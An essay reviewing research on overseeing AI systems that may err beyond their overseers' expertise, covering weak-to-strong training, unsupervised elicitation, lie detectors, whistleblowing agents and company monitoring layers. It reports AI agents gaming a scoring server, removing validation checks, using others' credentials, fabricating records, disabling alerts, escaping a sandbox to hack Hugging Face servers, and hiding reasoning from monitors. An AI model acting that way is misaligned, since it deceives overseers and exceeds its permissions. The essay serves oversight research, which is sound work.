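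Clymer and colleagues then wrote tests that separated following an instruction from the features that usually accompany it. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the answer in capitals. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction was explicitly to give inaccurate ones.

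Across all the tests, LLaMA-30B chose the correct response 66% of the time, but it chose the response that was more predictable to an untrained copy 70% of the time. Its training had apparently taught it to judge whether a response resembles text on the internet more than whether it follows the instruction. A few hundred examples from the new task brought it close to a perfect score on most of the tests, so it was capable of doing better. Larger models generalised better across ordinary changes of task, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to separate these two criteria.

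The 15 most difficult changes of task became the GENIES benchmark. The best of seven training methods scored near or below chance on six of them. The models tested are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But the engineers' monitor could make the same kind of mistake. If sound analyses in its training usually adjust for many characteristics, the monitor may learn to approve analyses that do so, even when they are unsound.

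### Learning from a weaker teacher

The training labels in GENIES were correct, but overseers in an unfamiliar field also get some labels wrong. Weak-to-strong training reproduces this problem by training a large model on a smaller model's flawed labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The large models nearly always outperformed the small models that labeled their data, but how far they closed the gap to a large model trained on correct labels varied widely.

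| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Effect of the most helpful change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels along |
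| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 percentage points more after extra training on conversations without ratings |

On the language questions, it helped to add a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. This works if the student already has a good idea of the right answer and needs the labels mainly to learn what the question is. The larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than the smaller ones, perhaps because a small teacher's mistakes follow no pattern that a large student can easily learn.

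The last row of the table is closest to monitoring fuzzy work and has the weakest results. Burns and colleagues do not know why. They found that when the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy first rose during training and then fell as the student began to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about five percentage points more of the gap, but finding that peak requires the correct labels.

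The experiments may also make the problem look easier than it is. Language models are trained on huge amounts of human writing, so they may imitate people's mistakes much more easily than a small model's. A monitor that imitated people's mistakes would be the human simulator described in the latent-knowledge problem. The engineers' mistake is particularly easy to learn because it follows the simple rule of approving adjustment. The strong models' training data also probably included human discussions of similar questions. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to draw out of a model.

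In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used six collections of human preferences, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each student model on a weak teacher's labels for one collection, then tested both student and teacher on the other two collections in the same category.

Success on the first collection did not reliably predict success on the others. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap between its teacher and a student trained on correct labels on the collection it had trained on, but did slightly worse than its teacher on another. The percentage was so high because the gap was tiny. A student gets this score if it beats its teacher by 1.23 percentage points when training on correct labels would have gained only 0.08.

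Le and colleagues got better results by penalising changes to the student's internal representations, reasoning that training on one collection overwrites features that would have been useful on others. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it still failed in some cases. One student beat its teacher by 0.33 points on the collection it was trained on and by 4.69 on a second, but scored 2.61 points lower than its teacher on a third. Overseers with labels for only the first two would have concluded that the training generalised.

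### Automating the search for better methods

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents find better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The weaker model, or teacher, had half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. Both had to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

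The agents could get some information about the correct labels from a server that held them and returned a PGR for each submission. They could submit as often as they liked. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, acknowledges that the agents could therefore use the test data to choose between methods. One agent trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built the next model on it. Agents could also discover a correct label by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that cheated. But even agents that don't cheat will tend to find methods that suit one particular test if they keep whatever scores best.

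New tasks therefore give better evidence. The researchers retuned the settings of two methods for these tasks but changed nothing else. The best method reached 0.94 on judging solutions to maths problems and 0.47 on judging code, about double the result of the human-tuned methods. The second reached 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the judgements the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

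Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems. Performance rose by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the one described in the technical account had a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may not have been tested at that scale. The researchers suspect they drew out the larger model's own judgements poorly, and they tested only one simple way of doing so.

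Another of the agents' methods scored well, with a PGR of 0.75, but might not help the engineers. It trains on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the strong model groups them. This removes careless mistakes, because a wrong label stands out among similar examples that are labeled correctly. But the engineers label every bad adjustment "sound". If the model groups the analyses with bad adjustments together, their labels will all agree, and the method will tend to keep them.

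Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most safety research lacks. It hopes that a method that works in many domains could later be used to train models to judge fuzzier work, such as planning research projects. No server would hold the correct labels for that work, so agents could not search for a method in the same way. They would have to use one found elsewhere, and the results on code and at production scale suggest that this can fail.

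### Eliciting knowledge without labels

If the overseers' labels are misleading, it may be better to do without them. Ye and Benton reduced the number of expert grades but still needed an expert who could judge any answer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no labels for the task at all. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model itself. The score for a set of labels D is

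U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem that both carry the label "true", and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the search may give every example the same label, which makes each label very easy to predict. The search works as follows:

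1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the labels so far.
3. It resolves any contradictions in whichever way gives the highest score.
4. It keeps the new labels if the score has risen. Early on, it sometimes keeps them even if the score has fallen, so that it does not get stuck.

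The model then trains on the labels it has produced.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with supplied labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The supplied labels were the benchmarks' correct answers, except in the third row, where each label came from one person. The last row matters most for overseers who know less than the model, because people scored only about 60% on that task. If overseers had supplied the labels, their errors would have limited the model's performance.

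Wen and colleagues also trained two versions of an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4, one with ICM labels and the other with the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. The two did equally well on average, but the version without human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, offers an explanation for such results. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a starting view of which patterns are plausible, so searching for coherent labels favours patterns the model can describe briefly. The paper calls the search unsupervised but the whole pipeline semi-supervised. The engineers' monitor could work this way only if its original training text had given it a concept of sound statistics.

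ICM cannot find a concept that the model does not associate with the task. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to know about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. Sound statistics is a much less arbitrary concept, but it is similar to statistics that look careful. Labels based on either concept would be coherent, so coherence alone would not show which one ICM had found. Wen and colleagues accept that people still have to check whether a model interprets its task as intended.

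### When another feature is easier to find

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how prompting methods and linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, perform when the data contain a feature more noticeable than the truth. Some methods used no labels. Others learned from an easy labeled task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger, and were then applied to a harder one.

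Most of the methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on maths problems when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, even though the character was right no more often than chance. Extra punctuation reduced accuracy less, and changing the tense barely affected it. The researchers wanted a collection of political statements sorted by factual accuracy, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning.

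The methods also failed to show when a question had no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with claims about what governments ought to do. A useful method would have given confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the political claims, but every method was about equally confident on both. A monitor with this fault would be as confident about a disputed point of statistics as about simple arithmetic.

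Combining several probes, or adding an easy labelled task to an unsupervised method, helped only sometimes. In place of ICM, the study used a substitute that needs less compute and gives labels of similar accuracy, in which a model repeatedly labels examples with its own earlier labels in the prompt. The study also left out fine-tuning and weak-to-strong training, and some of its data sets were artificial. The results show that high accuracy on clean benchmarks is weak evidence for this family of methods, but they do not rule out better methods.

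The engineers' trial probably contains the kind of feature that causes trouble. It is easy to see whether an analysis adjusts for patients' characteristics, and doing so usually goes with good work. Checking that it adjusts only for things the treatment could not have changed takes more reasoning, and the two criteria give different results on only a small share of analyses.

### Contradictions between answers

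An overseer can detect some errors without knowing the right answer, because if a model gives two answers that cannot both be true, at least one is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such contradictions in chess, forecasting and legal judgements. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that a sporting record would get worse and then better again over the years. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

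Each of these checks only requires an evaluator to know a rule that connects the answers, for example that a record can never get worse. The evaluator doesn't have to play chess as well as the engine or know what the record will be.

The engineers could use the same approach by having their system analyse the trial twice, with and without the adjustment. One analysis finds 30 fewer strokes per thousand patients and the other finds no effect. If the system presents both as estimates of the drug's total effect, the engineers can tell that something is wrong without knowing any statistics. But they don't know which analysis to reject, and they might well keep the adjusted one because it looks more careful. Somebody also has to think to compare the two analyses.

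Consistency checks are better at revealing inconsistent mistakes than mistakes a system makes every time. A system that always adjusts for blood pressure at six months, for example, will pass because it gives the same wrong answer however the engineers phrase the question or order the data. Training a model to pass these checks could even make the problem worse, because the model could become consistent by applying the wrong method everywhere.

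### Lie detectors and confessions

A system may also hide flaws it has detected in its work. Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), which Cundy and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to catch this while people or models label answers for training. A probe estimates how likely each answer is to be deceptive, using the system's internal activations as it processes the answer. Suspicious answers go to an expensive labeller that the developers trust, and the rest go to a cheaper one that is easier to fool.

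Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested SOLiD on models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models' activations separated lies from honest answers more cleanly, and this outweighed any greater skill at exploiting the cheap labeller. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies fell from 34% of the final model's answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

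The detector did much worse when its own training examples came from a different data set. The table gives the share of honest answers that it wrongly flagged when the researchers set it to catch 90% of lies.

| Source of the detector's training examples | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same data set | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other data sets | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

For every 10,000 honest answers from Qwen, the trusted labeller would have to review 190 with the original detector and at least 4,300 with a detector from another data set. The detectors from other data sets let through no more deception than the original, but only with this much extra review. The engineers would probably have to use a detector from another field, because they could not supply examples of statistical lies. The experiment was also artificial, because anyone who read the whole conversation could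 identify the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that an ordinary monitor reading the text would have done better than the probe there, so it is still unknown how well the method works on lies that the text does not reveal.

In related work in 2025, OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a confession, a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting to cheating did not lower the model's reward. Unlike a probe's score, a confession can state in plain words what the model did wrong.

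Both methods depend on what the system believes. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, reporting what is true. If the engineers' system regards the adjustment as good practice, it is not lying when it recommends the analysis, and it has nothing to confess. The methods are more likely to catch the claim about the robustness check, at least if the system has some record that the check never ran.

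Lie detectors and confessions could nevertheless uncover some domain failures. Suppose the system has learned that adjusting for blood pressure is wrong, but also that the engineers approve of analyses that do it, so it makes the adjustment and does not mention the problem. A detector might flag the analysis, or the system might confess, and the engineers would learn of an error they could not have recognised themselves. As systems come to know more than their overseers, a larger share of domain failures may be errors that the system knows about but does not disclose.

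### Flagging whatever is unusual

Anomaly detection doesn't need examples of failure. The overseers collect work they trust, and the monitor flags whatever differs from it. In principle, this can catch failures nobody has thought of. But it can also flag good work just because it is new, and it misses errors that are common in the trusted work.

Canavan and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained methods on short computer scripts that were all or almost all safe. They then measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen safe script above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. None of the methods trained on these scripts scored above 0.75. The probe trained on the sizes of numbers instead of scripts scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

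The 0.87 result is a striking example of judgement carrying over from an easy task to a distant one. The other results are discouraging, but Canavan and colleagues did not design those methods to detect anomalies, and a detector built for that purpose might do better.

The engineers' result would depend mostly on who chose the trusted work. If they used analyses they had approved themselves, about 4% would contain the bad adjustment, and the monitor would learn to treat it as a normal way to analyse a trial. If a biostatistician had chosen the analyses, adjusting for a variable measured after treatment might stand out, because good analyses never do it. The engineers would then get a useful warning even if nobody had described the error to them. They would also get warnings about every new but legitimate technique, and would have to distinguish these from real errors.

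### Training assistants on objectives that a computer can check

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, proposed in 2026 that developers train specialised models for oversight rather than wait for general-purpose models to become good at it. His reason is that many oversight tasks are hard to do but easy to verify. For example, a request that makes a coding assistant insert malicious software is difficult to find but easy to confirm once found. A computer can therefore score enormous numbers of attempts, and a model can learn from the scores.

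Transluce has trained such assistants for two tasks. One assistant searches for prompts that make a model behave badly, and another model judges whether the resulting behaviour is harmful. The other assistant describes what activates a particular part of a neural network. Each description's score depends on how accurately a language model can use it to predict when that part will be active. An assistant with 8 billion parameters produced better descriptions than the much larger GPT-4, which suggests that a model can be good at a particular kind of oversight without being the most capable overall.

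Steinhardt extends the approach to three questions about an AI system: what happened, what could have happened and why it happened. Developers can ask each question about the system's behaviour, its internal representations or its training data. An explanation of why something happened can be tested, for example, by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the effect changes. He would judge the finished assistants by how accurately people who have used them can answer questions about a system.

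These objectives mostly concern facts about the AI system. An assistant could establish that the engineers' system chose the six-month blood pressure because a prompt mentioned careful adjustment, and an experiment could confirm it, but that would not show that the choice was a mistake. In the discussion of the proposal, a commenter raised the possibility of cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers. Steinhardt replied that such properties should break down into simpler ones that can be verified. Decomposition in general relies on the same hope and has the same limits. The commenter also asked how reliable the assistants would remain if developers trained other systems against them. Those systems might learn to deceive the assistants. Using the assistants only for inspection would avoid some of this but make them less useful. Steinhardt's own list of open questions includes how to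 evaluate an assistant when human judgement is unreliable.

In some fields, though, a computer can also check the substance of the work. The engineers could simulate thousands of trials in which they set the drug's effect themselves, then run the system's analysis on each. If the simulated drug prevents 30 strokes per thousand by lowering blood pressure, the faulty analysis will report an effect close to zero, and the engineers will see that it is wrong. A monitor could train on such simulations without labels from a statistician.

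The engineers would still need to know how the drug works. If they simulated a drug that prevented strokes without changing anyone's blood pressure, the adjusted analysis would give the right answer and pass the test. Simulation requires the engineers to understand medicine rather than statistics, which helps only if they know more about medicine. It would probably help these engineers, because everyone involved knows that a blood-pressure drug lowers blood pressure.

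### Measuring success without labels

With any of these methods, overseers still need to find out whether the monitor works on the task that matters. Clymer and colleagues point out that it is difficult by definition to know whether a reward model generalises to a domain where people cannot measure the result. They compare their tests to a wind tunnel, which gives engineers reason to trust an aircraft part before it flies. Canavan and colleagues add that a failure may go undetected, for example if overseers use an unsupervised method to look for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice.

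Sandwiching avoids this problem where experts exist, but it takes more work than one might expect. In the engineers' case, a random sample of 200 analyses would contain about eight bad adjustments. If the monitor caught six of the eight, its estimated recall for that error would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 97%.

Sandwiching also puts people back in the role that small models play in weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether their results hold when children about nine years old supervise a strong model. Such an experiment would include real human mistakes, which may be easier for a model to imitate than another model's.

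When a field has no experts, researchers can only run the experiment in other fields and extrapolate. Suppose a method works in all 20 fields where they try it. If the new field were a random draw from the same population, the method's chance of failing there could still be as high as 14%, since a method that fails in 14% of fields would pass 20 tests in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). The new field is also not a random draw, because the 20 test fields all have experts, who have usually written textbooks that the monitor was probably trained on. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by including fields that barely appear in the monitor's training data and measuring how quickly its recall falls as the amount of training text on a field decreases.

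## Whistleblowing and monitoring in practice

In everyday use, nobody plants the failures a monitor has to find or keeps a list of the correct answers. Employees and auditors who uncover fraud in companies, and experts who review papers for scientific journals, have long worked under these conditions. Research on fraud detection and peer review gives some idea of how much finding failures depends on access to the evidence and how much on knowledge of the subject.

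### Who uncovers fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17%, while the news media and industry regulators revealed 13% each. Auditors, whose job is to examine accounts, revealed 10%, and the federal securities regulator revealed 7%.

Tips play an even larger part in the 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which covers 1,921 cases from around the world. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, while external audits exposed 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees. Most of the cases involved people stealing from their employers, for example through false expense claims, which a colleague can recognise without knowing much accounting.

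Employees' main advantage seems to be access, since they see what happens day to day. They also far outnumber auditors, so the figures don't show that a typical employee is better at finding fraud than a typical auditor.

Access to records is sometimes not enough to detect a problem. In 2002, internal auditors at the telecommunications company WorldCom found about $3.8 billion of running costs that the company had recorded as investments, which spreads a cost over several years. If a company pays $100 million to use other companies' networks and records the payment as an asset that lasts ten years, only $10 million is subtracted from this year's profit, so the profit looks $90 million higher than it should. Many people could have read the ledger entries, but they needed to know some accounting to see what was wrong.

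Both sets of figures cover only detected frauds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. It draws on the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after which the firm's former clients came under unusually close scrutiny. If close scrutiny reveals three times as many frauds as usual, at companies no more dishonest than others, then ordinary scrutiny must miss at least two thirds of them.

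A company could estimate a monitor's recall in a similar way, by investigating a random sample of unflagged work much more thoroughly than usual. As with fraud, the estimate would leave out any failures the investigators couldn't recognise.

### What expert reviewers miss

Peer reviewers can read the whole paper and usually know the field. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average.

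In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers, each with nine major errors, to 607 reviewers at one journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training during the study, but it had little effect.

The reviewers may have noticed more than they reported, since someone who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. Even so, these results are a problem for any plan that relies on an expert to find what a monitor missed. If the engineers with the clinical trial asked one biostatistician to read an analysis from start to finish, they might well overlook the blood-pressure adjustment.

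More reviewers would help, though less with errors that few people notice. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding an obvious error and a 10% chance of finding a subtle one, three independent reviewers have a 94% chance of finding the obvious error and a 27% chance of finding the subtle one.

AI monitors usually have excellent access, because a company can let them read every log and message. Like the peer reviewers, however, they can have all the evidence and may still not recognise what is wrong with it.

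### AI systems that report misconduct

In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents tasks in which they came across evidence of staged misconduct. Nobody asked the agents to report it. According to Slavkovik and colleagues, an agent counted as attempting to whistleblow if, without the user's approval, it emailed an official, the media or an internal authority, or saved incriminating correspondence in an unsanctioned location.

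How often agents did this varied widely between model families. Encouraging an agent to act morally raised the rate substantially. Giving it a more complex task lowered the rate, as did giving it more tools and a detailed workflow.

These results mostly concern whether agents are willing to report misconduct. A sentence about acting morally doesn't tell an agent which conduct is wrong, so the agents that reported more after reading it could probably recognise the misconduct already. The effect of complex tasks is harder to interpret, because an agent with more to do may overlook the evidence. Researchers could check this by asking the agents that stayed silent whether anything in the files had looked wrong.

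Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's abilities and risks, describes a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional drug company. The model emailed the US Food and Drug Administration about planned fraud in a clinical trial. The engineers' case is different, though it looks similar. The drug company was falsifying safety data, which someone can recognize as wrong without knowing statistics. The error in the engineers' system was unintentional, so its files would contain no evidence of fraud.

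The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes similar behaviour. According to a passage quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers* (2026), Anthropic observed it only when the model was working in an organisation "engaged in deliberate concealment of serious harm". Anthropic calls the behaviour unintended and recommends against giving these models powerful tools where they may see information that a reasonable person could take as evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. A reasonable person can usually recognise deliberate concealment without special training, so these are again mainly conduct failures.

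### Proposals for reporting channels

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI companies should train their internal AI systems to report misconduct and give them channels for doing so. It reasons that employees may lose their detailed understanding of research as AI systems take over more of it, whereas the systems will have access to files, messages and logs that contain evidence.

In one example, an agent working on a training pipeline finds that an external account has access to unreleased models. It discovers that its own user granted the access and disabled the alerts for unauthorised access, and it reports this without telling the user. An employee with access to the same files could recognise most of this without knowing how to train a model.

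The proposal's examples of reportable misconduct are violations of security policies or the company's safety framework, theft, and sabotage of AI research. Sabotage is the most likely of these to be a domain failure, because someone could ruin an experiment by choosing an unsuitable method that looks reasonable to a non-specialist.

In another of its examples, one decision depends on both kinds of knowledge. An assistant notices that someone has removed three test cases from a safety evaluation because they were "flaky", meaning they gave inconsistent results. It finds that two senior engineers approved the change, that a ticket documents the problem and that improved tests have replaced the old ones, so it files no report. The assistant can look up the approvals and the ticket, but it has to know something about safety testing to judge whether the new tests are better.

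Nobody yet knows how reliable such reports would be. *AIs as Whistleblowers* warns that AI systems may have less context than employees and be worse at judging the strength of evidence, so their false reports could drown out the real ones. It calls for evaluations of whether systems can tell when a report is appropriate, and asks whether anyone can define a reasonable standard of correctness. It suggests that, in the meantime, companies act on the reports as little as possible.

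Slavkovik and colleagues sketch rules for handling reports about the company that produced a system. Reports go first to internal compliance staff, and can go to an independent auditor or a regulator if the matter is urgent or the internal process fails. To qualify as whistleblowing, a report must be coherent and not contradict highly reliable evidence. If the engineers screened their monitor's flags this way, they could reject a false claim that a check never ran, because it would contradict the log. But a mistaken objection to adjusting for blood pressure measured before the trial would pass, because it is coherent and doesn't contradict any log.

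Their mechanism also relies on a function, Violated(e, I), which returns the norms in a set I that an event e breaks. They treat it abstractly because they are concerned with what should happen after a violation, but for a domain failure, building the function is the hard part.

### What companies tell their monitors to look for

Companies already run monitors on their own AI systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, followed by a human response. The table draws on two news reports about that post, Diario TI's *OpenAI* and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

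| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Flag worrying patterns, at the cost of some false alarms |
| Reviewer model | Recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations |
| Investigative agent | The agent's full history | Reconstructs what happened, running code if necessary |
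| Automated investigation | The transcript, network logs and other records | Decides, for sensitive work, whether to alert a person |

The reviewer model should flag the engineers' claim that they ran a robustness check, because they didn't run it and the claim is deceptive. But OpenAI designed these layers to find misalignment, so an honest statistical mistake like the blood-pressure adjustment is outside their specification.

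OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. If the probes missed some new kind of failure every time, the chance that at least one of k cases would reach the reviewer is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

This is about 50% for 14 cases and 90% for 45. Sampling could therefore show the reviewer a common failure fairly quickly, but a rare one might go unnoticed for a long time. The reviewer also has to recognise what it receives. If the 40 bad adjustments in every 1,000 analyses got past the probes, the reviewer would see about two of them, but it would be looking for something else.

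OpenAI has other ways to find failures that nobody listed in advance. Its auditing agents, which try to provoke misbehaviour, have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records. In monitoring real work, OpenAI found an agent that had disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering those alerts. These are again conduct failures, and OpenAI acknowledges that what it learns from observing its models depends partly on "the failures our monitors can detect".

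OpenAI also has a model read conversations for signs in the user's reactions, including unconscious ones, that an answer failed to help, and then work out what went wrong. This would probably not reveal a bad adjustment at the time, because the engineers would be pleased with the analysis. It might reveal one if they came back later, puzzled that a larger trial had contradicted their result.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

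OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring after an incident in July 2026. During a test of their hacking skills, a group of its agents escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained some of its credentials. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active in the evaluations where this began.

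OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it strengthened the monitors, so it could choose what they looked for and which records they read with this incident in mind. A monitor that flags a known incident early may do much worse on one its designers have never seen. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation had appeared.

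Replaying a single incident doesn't measure false alarms. If the same monitors had also raised 200 alerts a day about harmless activity, the security team might not have looked at the important one in time. The replay also can't show how much the improvements to the monitors mattered, because no misalignment monitors were active when the incident began. The previous monitors might also have raised an early alert if OpenAI had switched them on.

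A detection in September is stronger evidence, because nobody knew in advance that anything would go wrong. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the monitors were probably well prepared for this kind of failure, since the July incident also began with an escape to the internet.

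OpenAI could learn more by keeping one version of the monitors unchanged and testing it on incidents that people later discover by other means. Some of those incidents should be of kinds that did not influence the monitors' design.

### Testing monitors on invented failures

Companies don't have enough real incidents to measure a monitor's recall, so they test it on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing harmful actions a misaligned system might take. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both do this. Like benchmarks, these tests cover only failures that somebody has thought of.

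According to GovAI, Anthropic discloses how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of the flagged ones get through later filters to a human reviewer. The difference could be large. If three stages each pass on 90% of real failures, and their mistakes are independent, only 73% (0.9³) of the failures reach a person.

OpenAI discloses that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees catch only the obvious cases. Despite its blind spot, the engineers' monitor would do equally well on a test of only obvious cases.

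OpenAI has also said it cannot yet confidently measure how many failures its monitor misses in open-ended use, as IT Brief UK reported. It added that the monitor had found cases people would probably have missed. The monitor can be useful even if its recall is unknown, because people can fix the real failures it finds.

Audits of unflagged work could narrow the uncertainty. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no failures, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.1%. A million transcripts could still contain up to 1,000 failures, plus any that the reviewers failed to recognise.

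### What a monitor gains from readable reasoning

Guan and colleagues found that monitors do much better when they can read an agent's reasoning. They score a monitor by multiplying its recall by the share of sound cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flagged cases by coin toss would score 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), while one with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would score 0.76 (0.8 × 0.95). Unlike precision, this score doesn't change when failures become rarer, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

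In some of their tests, the researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor has to tell from the agent's output whether the addition affected what the agent did. Other tests use problems with only a few known routes to the right answer, and the monitor has to find one of those routes in the agent's reasoning.

The second kind of test is closer to looking for a domain failure. In one example, the agent has to use the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about remainders in division. A monitor needs little mathematics to find the theorem if the agent's reasoning names it, but otherwise has to recognise the method.

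Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that developers can sometimes replace a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, performs about as well and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run. Weak monitors also got better at examining a strong agent when they used more computation, especially if they could read the agent's reasoning. This is useful for companies whose most capable model is the one they need to monitor.

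In many of the tests, monitors also did substantially better when the researchers asked the agent follow-up questions about its work and let the monitor read the reasoning behind its replies. For example, the engineers could ask their system why it had used the blood pressure measured at six months. Its reasoning might mention that the drug could have changed this measurement, even if the system had dismissed the concern. The monitor could then report the concern in words the engineers would understand.

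If the system had never considered the problem, its reasoning would only explain why careful analysts adjust for patients' characteristics, and the monitor would need to know enough statistics to disagree. Readable reasoning therefore helps most with errors the system has at least partly noticed.

### Reasoning that reveals less

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that reading a model's reasoning is a promising but possibly fragile way to supervise AI systems. They recommended that developers consider how development decisions affect monitorability. Guan and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the models they tested.

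OpenAI then reported a decline in GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's warning that if future models declined in the same way, the company would probably soon have "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors" with its current monitors. OpenAI said it was investigating alternatives, including methods that read a model's internal activations.

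Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, according to safety researchers, Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. She notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

Three days after Astra's launch, Pachocki (2026) discussed the difficulty of monitoring AI models in his piece *An Alien Mind*. OpenAI had relied mainly on reading models' reasoning to check whether its alignment methods worked. According to a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable because models interact with people, tools and other AI systems in increasingly complex ways and have more control over their own reasoning. He expects that the pace of AI development may depend on how confidently people can monitor these systems.

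By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring as one of several layers of protection, alongside measures such as isolating models from the internet during training. It defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect "mistakes or unsafe behavior" from a model's reasoning and actions, a definition broad enough to include the engineers' problem.

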